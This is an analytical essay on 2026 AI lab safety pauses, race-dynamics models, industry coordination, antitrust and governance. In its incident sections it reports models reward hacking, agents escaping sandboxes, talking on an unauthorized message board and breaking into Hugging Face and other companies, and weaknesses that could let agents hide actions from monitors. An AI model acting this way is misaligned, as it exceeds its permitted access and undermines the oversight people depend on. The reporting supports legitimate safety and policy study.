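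Experts disagreed about Anthropic's motives. Henry Ajder, who advises companies on AI, didn't think the restriction was for show and found Anthropic's claims substantial. In an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing security tools or said how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. She thought that withholding the model served the company's image and kept outside experts from checking its claims. Both may be right, since a restriction can protect the public and also improve the company's image. Khlaaf's objection matters more for future cases, because if a company alone decides who may test a model, it can also exaggerate or understate the danger.

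According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had also thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview in February after finding signs of *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in training without doing the task properly. The model was writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

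In April the company found that it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams stopped work on most new features.

A later experiment suggests that checking the tasks was worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model was willing to attack other companies' systems, tamper with its own rewards and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did nothing comparable in the cybersecurity simulations. The company ran the experiment itself and concedes that such cheating isn't the only cause of bad behavior, but the result makes it plausible that the month-long freeze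 prevented some harm.

Anthropic published this account on August 31, when it had good reason to remind people of its earlier caution. But the account is not especially flattering, since it also describes several mistakes in the training system that might have taught models to hide their reasoning, and reviewers who dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

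Anthropic launched two more models in June. It offered Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse, to everyone, and the more powerful Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Within days it switched both off for all customers because the US Commerce Department had intervened.

On June 12 the department issued an export control directive, a type of order normally used to restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. It required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic reportedly could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone.

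The government was concerned that a possible *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, might let people use Fable 5 for restricted cybersecurity tasks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company agreed that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair legal process "grounded in technical facts."

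The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic has since released updated versions of both models.

This case is weak evidence about Anthropic's restraint, because the company had judged Fable 5 safe enough to sell. It shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market within days. But Commerce acted through a law written for exports and gave little public explanation, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the order prevented serious harm. The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, which makes its judgment harder to trust.

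### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its *agents* (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to communicate and reach the internet. From July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Fortune (2026) reports that they also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

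In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and nothing suggests that harming it was their goal.

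OpenAI had a chance to stop this a week earlier. According to its August incident report, the agents' activity had caused an outage in one of its internal systems by July 4, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. Its staff blocked a route the agents might use and removed exposed passwords. They later rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests then resumed.

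OpenAI would probably have lost only some days of testing if it had stopped for longer on July 5. No launch depended on the model, which OpenAI (2026) describes as a research prototype that it never intended to release, so it is hard to blame the decision on a wish to sell this model sooner. OpenAI seems to have treated the outage as a technical fault to repair, when it was also evidence about what the agents would do.

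Another reason for suspicion was an internal model that OpenAI has described as often continuing to try, unlike earlier models, after it ran into the limits of its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Yet OpenAI's monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every test in which models used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI already had adequate protection but had not applied it to its own research.

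A rule about releases could not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI never released the prototype. The ordinary business argument for caution was also weak, since a company usually expects customers to complain only after it has sold them something. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on July 21. OpenAI shut the prototype down, restricted access to it, and asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, to review the incident.

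### OpenAI's two training pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It soon let them run code again in limited ways. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, more than five weeks after admitting responsibility for the break-in. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

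OpenAI said that the new precautions had caused "great cost and delays". It gave no total, but said that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output. A company under pressure to cut costs will notice an expense of that size.

The monitoring also has a stopping rule. If the system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is better than most of the written commitments to pause because nobody has to prove first that the model is dangerous.

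These precautions did not prevent another incident. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, about a month after OpenAI described stronger barriers that it was still putting in place. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed the training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had other agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired these before restarting. It reported no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, which is a fairly narrow assurance.

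OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23, so for three weeks the public did not know the pause was over. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had published findings the day before. In a pilot review earlier that year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity connected with its agents.

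OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access. It built an offline collection of web pages for them to practice on, which is less convenient and perhaps less realistic than the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but it hasn't explained what would count as better.

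OpenAI has been similarly vague about the evidence it needs before continuing to train. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a *safety case*, the evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear companies use to show that something is safe enough. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this when it resumed training three days later.

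### Releasing a model rated "Critical"

While OpenAI was dealing with the first break-in, it was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework, for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

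OpenAI kept many Astra projects on hold until they met stricter security standards, though some training continued. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI had set the threshold, run the tests, designed the safeguards and decided they were sufficient.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports several results that favor the release. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

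A refusal rate of 91.5 percent is a large improvement, but determined attackers try more than once. If each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI therefore adds filters and watches for suspicious accounts, and it limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. The other result is harder to interpret because Astra may have become more obedient, or it may only have learned to recognize a kind of test that OpenAI had good reason to prepare it for.

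There were reasonable arguments for the release. A model that finds flaws also helps people repair them, and Anthropic was updating its own advanced models at the time, so the public would probably not have been much safer if only OpenAI had waited. No catastrophe has followed, but that is weak evidence that the release was safe. Even if it had added a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, there would be a more than 99 percent chance that it caused none in the first three months.

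OpenAI was more cautious with the next version. On September 28 news came out that it had halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to unauthorized behavior that OpenAI had to weigh against the model's abilities. OpenAI had reportedly rushed its tests to meet a launch date two years earlier, but this time it cancelled a launch because of concerns from testing. It did so before any customer had used the model and while it was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars.

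After a short delay of seven weeks, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to paying subscribers and software developers on November 17. OpenAI reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Seven weeks may be long enough to correct a model's behavior, or only long enough to improve its score on the tests that revealed the problem.

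GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are both rated Critical in cybersecurity and High, one level lower, in biology and chemistry. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated High for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded by expanding monitoring and tightening filters.

In early September, a Critical rating was new enough to require weeks of special preparation. By mid-November, OpenAI had given the same rating to Sol, a model it recommends for everyday work. Releasing Sol may be reasonable if the safeguards are good enough, but a Critical rating evidently no longer delays a model's general release for long.

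### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic discovered its own summer incidents when it reviewed records of 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. On July 30, it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. An outside testing company's environment had been open to the internet by mistake. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

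The models had been running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities. Anthropic partly blames the tests, in which Claude was told that it had no internet access when it did. Its preliminary findings also point to two faults in the models. They may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models. It monitored some of its high-risk tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards, and it had given the least attention to tests run by other companies.

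Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks while it built a system to block escape attempts. By the end of August it had resumed both kinds of test and most of this training, though some tasks were still waiting for manual review. Like OpenAI, Anthropic decided for itself when its repairs were good enough. It said it planned to have METR independently review the incidents.

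Other companies had similar accidents. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into another company during a test. Google disclosed in September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. If four developers can each lose track of a model during testing, the cause is unlikely to be one careless company. A company that finds such an incident in its records also may not report it unless somebody asks.

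On November 30, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading and 13 days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2, Amodei announced another pause. Anthropic had postponed its next frontier model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. It is moving more than 100 technical employees to this work from the teams that make models more capable.

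Amodei emphasized that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses and moved sensitive training to isolated computers, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

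Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can be dangerous inside a company before anyone decides to release it, and the wait addresses that problem. Two weeks is a short time to find a fault that a model might hide, but it's better than using the model immediately.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the company's delays as costly in an essay. Despite the article's title, Anthropic has continued to release models, and its existing customers lose nothing. The cost will come later, if its next model reaches the market after a rival's. Amodei also wrote that a complete halt to AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

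### How much stopping there has been

Put side by side, the stops of 2026 are numerous but short:

| What stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic discarded three days' work | Signs of cheating |
| Changes to Anthropic's training tasks | About a month | Too many faulty tasks |
| Public access to Claude Fable 5 | 19 days | Government order |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in |
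| Anthropic's riskier training tasks | Several weeks, longer for some | Break-ins by its own models |
| Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | Several weeks | Possible Critical rating |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Newer version out seven weeks later | Unauthorized behavior |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | No particular incident |

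This record contradicts the claim that safety-minded companies will never give up speed for safety. The companies chose eight of these nine stops themselves. At least some were expensive, and in several cases the company acted on its own test results before the model had harmed anyone. There may be more such cases, since outsiders learned of Anthropic's February and April decisions only months later.

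Six of the eight voluntary stops came after the Hugging Face break-in, which seems to have changed what companies were prepared to spend on safety. This delay was tolerable because the break-in killed nobody and everyone could still correct the mistake. A company that takes a danger seriously only after such an incident offers much less protection when the first incident is a catastrophe.

The companies also chose pauses and delays that cost them relatively little. A company that pauses training or postpones a launch can keep selling its existing models. A company withdrew a frontier model that customers were already using only when the government made it do so. The record does not show what a safety-minded company would do if it found a serious fault in the product that brought in most of its revenue.

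The pauses are also much shorter than the delays that models of the race suggest would be useful. In Gan's calibration, even an industry-wide delay of up to 12 months left a catastrophe almost as likely as not. The longest of these pauses lasted about an eighth of that time and applied to only one company. The comparison is rough, because a few weeks spent repairing a known weakness may well reduce the danger more than the same few weeks of general delay. But the repairs would have to be far more effective than general delay for pauses this short to look sufficient.

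Each company also decided when to end its own pause. Outside reviewers found real problems at OpenAI, but they had no power to stop it from resuming training. A company has to judge whether its work is safe while watching its rivals release new models. So far, companies have always been able to restart before falling far behind, so we don't know what one would do if the repairs took a year.

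## Whether rivals can agree to slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is hard if both men want it.

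They both want *pacing*, which means slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. A company that paces alone gives up part of its lead, as the last two sections showed. An agreement could remove that loss, provided each company has good reason to honor it.

### When slowing down together pays

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research and institutions advance at a constant speed g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what safety research and institutions can handle. Once it goes further, both companies face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently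 end their profits.

A company's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Suppose, for illustration, that a year at full speed adds 30 percent to a company's own profit and takes 20 percent off its rival's, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both companies slow to that pace, each gives up 15 percentage points of growth a year but avoids losing 10 points to its rival's progress, for a net loss of only 5 points. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full 15 points.

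These two costs separate the possible outcomes:

| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | In general | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| 5 to 15 percent | Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15 percent | Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The example assumes that the risk stays the same however far the companies get ahead of safety. If the risk grows as they get further ahead, the paper replaces it with the constant risk that would make racing equally bad.

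An agreement matters most in the middle range. With a 10 percent risk and a 15 percent discount rate, pacing forever is worth ten times a company's current yearly profit, while racing forever is worth less than seven times. Both companies would rather pace, but if one expects the other to race regardless, it does best to race too. They could solve this by agreeing to pace until either one races, and then to race forever. The threat is credible because once one company races, the other has no better option than to race as well.

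Simpler models don't allow for this. In Armstrong's and Bueno de Mesquita's models, companies choose once, and in Gan's they pick a research share and keep it, so slowing down can't win lasting restraint from a rival and speeding up can't provoke a reaction. In Tan's model, the disaster didn't affect a company's decision because its rival was going to deploy immediately anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies watch each other and respond, so each compares a safe future with a dangerous one. People seem to behave somewhat like this, since participants in the race experiment also reacted to their rival's last move.

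The two companies would race even if racing carried a 3 percent yearly risk of killing everyone, or about 26 percent over ten years, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to others.

Both companies in the model also know the risk and agree on it. Real companies do neither, and one that puts the yearly risk at 2 percent has no reason to join a slowdown with one that puts it at 10 percent.

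Starting late also makes pacing harder. With a 10 percent risk, two equally advanced companies in the example would pause for up to about three years and three months to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer, they would do better to keep racing, because they would face the danger from their existing models throughout the wait. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, companies could sustain pacing at any risk above 2 percent, because they would give up so little speed. In Gan's model, by contrast, racing companies use extra safety to go faster.

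### When companies cannot see each other's progress

A company can build an AI system long before outsiders learn of it. When Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay to their model, a company that breaks the agreement gains a lead before its rival reacts. With the numbers above and a 6 percent yearly risk, pacing lasts only if each company learns of the other's progress within about a year. With a 10 percent risk, pacing survives a delay of almost six years. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when pacing is only slightly better for the companies than racing. In this version of the model, racing remains a possible outcome however high the risk is.

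In the model, a hidden AI system is harmless until its maker makes it public. A prototype that OpenAI never meant to release broke into Hugging Face, which shows that this assumption is too optimistic.

*Racing to Ruin* examines a starker choice, in which a company that stops can never restart, and the danger disappears once both have stopped. If each company can perfectly observe the other's progress, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the gain from getting slightly further ahead of a rival that has stopped. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. Even so, competing companies develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and often further.

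If companies are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can become self-sustaining. The delay would have to be very long, averaging more than 15 periods in a numerical example where one period of racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster. When companies learn sooner, they always stop eventually, but they go slightly past the safe point because each wants the other to stop first.

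Distrust makes it harder for companies to stop, and at some levels of trust a small increase in transparency is worse than none. In the same example, if each company sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop, the two can still stop together on an agreed date as long as news of the other's actions takes more than roughly 2.3 periods to arrive on average. With a shorter delay, each prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods, because a company can then stop first and expect a quick response.

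### What the companies promised in 2026

The first large appeal of 2026 for such an agreement came in July, when employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to back international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. The letter eventually had 1,386 signatures. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt to some new capabilities.

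In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI capabilities. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
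3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman agreed with the call for pacing and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Hassabis also expressed support. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

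Musk replied, "Dario is right." Neither his reply nor Altman's endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would be close to the worst arrangement in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because companies would keep racing where their rivals couldn't see them.

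On September 29, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards.

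| Step | What it commits anyone to | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing | Nobody |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Admitting outside evaluators | The evaluators |
| Amodei's proposed limits on progress | Nothing until companies agree | Evaluators, if companies admit them |
| White House Accord | Four layers of controls and audits, voluntarily | Each company's auditor and board committee |

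None of these steps limits how fast a company may develop AI. The Accord has no penalties, and the companies don't have to publish their audit results, so outsiders may not learn whether a company has kept its word. The slowdowns that the public could see by December 2026, such as OpenAI's 11-day training pause and Anthropic's postponement of its next model, came from companies acting alone.

Embedded evaluators are the most promising of these measures because they could address hidden progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would check whether a company follows its stated training and safety practices, and would report incidents. Permanent access matters because visiting reviewers may leave too early. For example, METR and Redwood published their review of OpenAI without verifying the company's repairs, which permanent evaluators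 could have checked.

To support an agreement to slow down, evaluators would have to tell competitors something about a company's unreleased models, which the company will be reluctant to allow. They might overcome that reluctance by certifying only that the company is within an agreed limit. But companies have not agreed on a limit, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave.

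The proposals for common standards are at an earlier stage. Amodei wants companies to start setting them voluntarily while legislation is pending, and the Accord's regular meetings could develop into a standards body. Without penalties, such a body could not make a reluctant member follow its rules.

Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its own precautions may not make up for a less careful industry. The six-week delay it announced in November shows that it will slow down on its own, but only a little.

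### Audits without a speed limit

Gan estimates that if the Accord's audits led every company to raise the share it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in his model would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. If companies spent the same share under a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4.1 percent.

Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If each month of research yielded 25 percent more knowledge and companies kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies would speed up in response, so it would fall only to 66 percent. In Gan's calculations, this speedup cancels between 26 and 34 percent of such reductions in risk.

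These figures come from a model whose 75 percent starting point is someone's judgment, so they don't measure how dangerous the real race is. Gan also doesn't model how well the audits would work. An auditor who discovered that an AI model was trying to escape might prevent a disaster, and the averages wouldn't reflect that. The more reliable conclusion is that audits leave each company's reward for speed in place, because this follows from the terms of the Accord and doesn't depend on the numbers.

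Gan thinks companies would break a voluntary pledge to slow down. In Gan's model, at the pace a common rule would set, a month of delay reduces the total hazard by only 0.25 percent, but a racing company would accept the delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least 8.3 percent. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic because companies in their model can retaliate against a cheater. Which model fits better depends largely on how quickly companies would discover cheating and how strongly they would respond. At present, companies often learn of each other's AI models only when someone announces them.

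### Antitrust law

An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output almost automatically. They judge many joint research projects and technical standards more leniently, under a *rule of reason* that weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. A safety test shared by several companies would probably be judged leniently, but a promise among rivals to delay better products looks more like an agreement to limit output.

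A safety motive may not be enough to protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was the problem, and the argument for pacing AI development is almost the same.

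Antitrust law is strict because rivals can cooperate in ways that harm the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research program to delay equipment that would reduce pollution. Leading AI companies could similarly abuse an agreement to slow down, using it to protect their position while newcomers waited, and some critics already suspect them of this.

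*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from cooperation that clearly benefits the public, such as joint testing or sharing information about dangers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) adds that the law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic raised as a possibility in June. Amodei also calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support. The law firm Crowell & Moring, cited by Gan, says even the Accord's meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

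The obstacle depends on who makes the decision to pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal published by GovAI, describes four arrangements:

- Developers pause voluntarily when their models fail a safety test, and only public pressure makes them do it.
- Developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions.
- A single auditor tests the models of several developers, who all pause if any model fails.
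- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Antitrust law threatens any slowdown that rests on an agreement among competitors. A company that slows down on its own avoids this risk, but its rivals may not slow down too. Obeying a legal requirement involves no such agreement, which is a strong practical argument for legislation. Federal prosecutors could also promise not to challenge a pause, but customers could still sue, and those who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses.

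### Washington and Beijing

The US government could remove much of this obstacle, but President Trump rejected the slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Trump was willing to sign an accord on audits later that month, so he evidently minds safety checks less than losing speed. The letter's signatories and Amodei rely on government help for the parts of pacing that companies can't achieve themselves.

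The usual reason for refusing to slow down is competition from Chinese developers. If they are nine months behind, American companies can together slow down by about nine months before losing their lead. They may have somewhat longer, because a developer that learns by imitating American models will also slow down if better ones arrive later. Alberto thinks China is far enough behind for American companies to slow down without losing their lead. Amodei wants to keep China behind by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models against theft, and preventing rivals from training models on the outputs of American ones.

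These measures would provide more time, but they could make it harder to reach the agreement he hopes for with Beijing. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. That is propaganda, but a Chinese official could reasonably hesitate to join a slowdown whose supporters also want to widen America's lead. Chinese developers also have no incentive to slow down if the agreement would leave them permanently second. And each side would have to trust inspections inside the other's data centers, when even American companies are only beginning to admit outsiders.

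### What the companies lobby for

If companies can't lawfully agree among themselves, they can ask for a law that binds them all, and several have. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the rules that Anthropic has proposed. Developers of the most powerful models would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic also suggests a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from seeking out lenient ones. Such rules would not themselves be an agreement on speed, but they would make one easier to verify.

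Altman asked for more in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. The companies' behavior toward actual bills has been less consistent:

| Measure | What it would do | Companies' positions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Require safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported it |
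| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Prevent states from enforcing their own rules | Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Make companies publish safety frameworks and follow them | Anthropic endorsed it |

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the strictest of the three. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state laws, and SB 53 became law.

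Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million, but its lobbying covered many subjects besides AI. Election spending is far larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It soon announced a campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

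OpenAI's calls for regulation may still be sincere despite these sums. Brockman gave his own money, and a company can honestly prefer one national law to fifty state laws. But if OpenAI helps defeat the state laws and Congress never passes a national one, there will be no law at all. Anthropic's actions have matched its statements more closely, although it also hesitated over the strictest bill.

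In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for federal legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz) reports that Amodei presents five elements as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws. Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei for assuming that good management and moderate caution can make the danger acceptably small. If that assumption is wrong, even a law that gave Anthropic everything it asked for might not slow the race enough.

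## Boards, trusts and employees as guardians of the mission

Until a law sets limits, the people who run each company decide when to stop. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive, so everyone in the chain gains from growth. OpenAI and Anthropic instead gave power over their boards to people who should have no financial stake. If a chief executive wants to release a profitable model that is too dangerous, these guardians can stop the release without losing money.

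The guardians of a company's mission need more than a legal right to dismiss its chief executive. They have to learn of the danger in time, and much of what they know comes from the executives they may have to overrule. They also need enough independence to act against people they probably like and admire. The company then has to survive the dismissal, because if its staff and technology move to a competitor, the guardians lose control of the work and the danger remains.

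Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of this kind power over investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let an independent board look after the brand's social mission. But in 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli branch over that board's objections, and in 2025 Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of removing the chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism.

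### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, with four of its six directors voting to remove him. Their official reason, which Fan and Nguyen quote in a law review article on the crisis, was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains.

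One of the four, Helen Toner, later gave examples. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. If she is right, the directors lacked the information they needed to judge whether OpenAI was being careful, and it was reasonable to dismiss Altman for keeping it from them.

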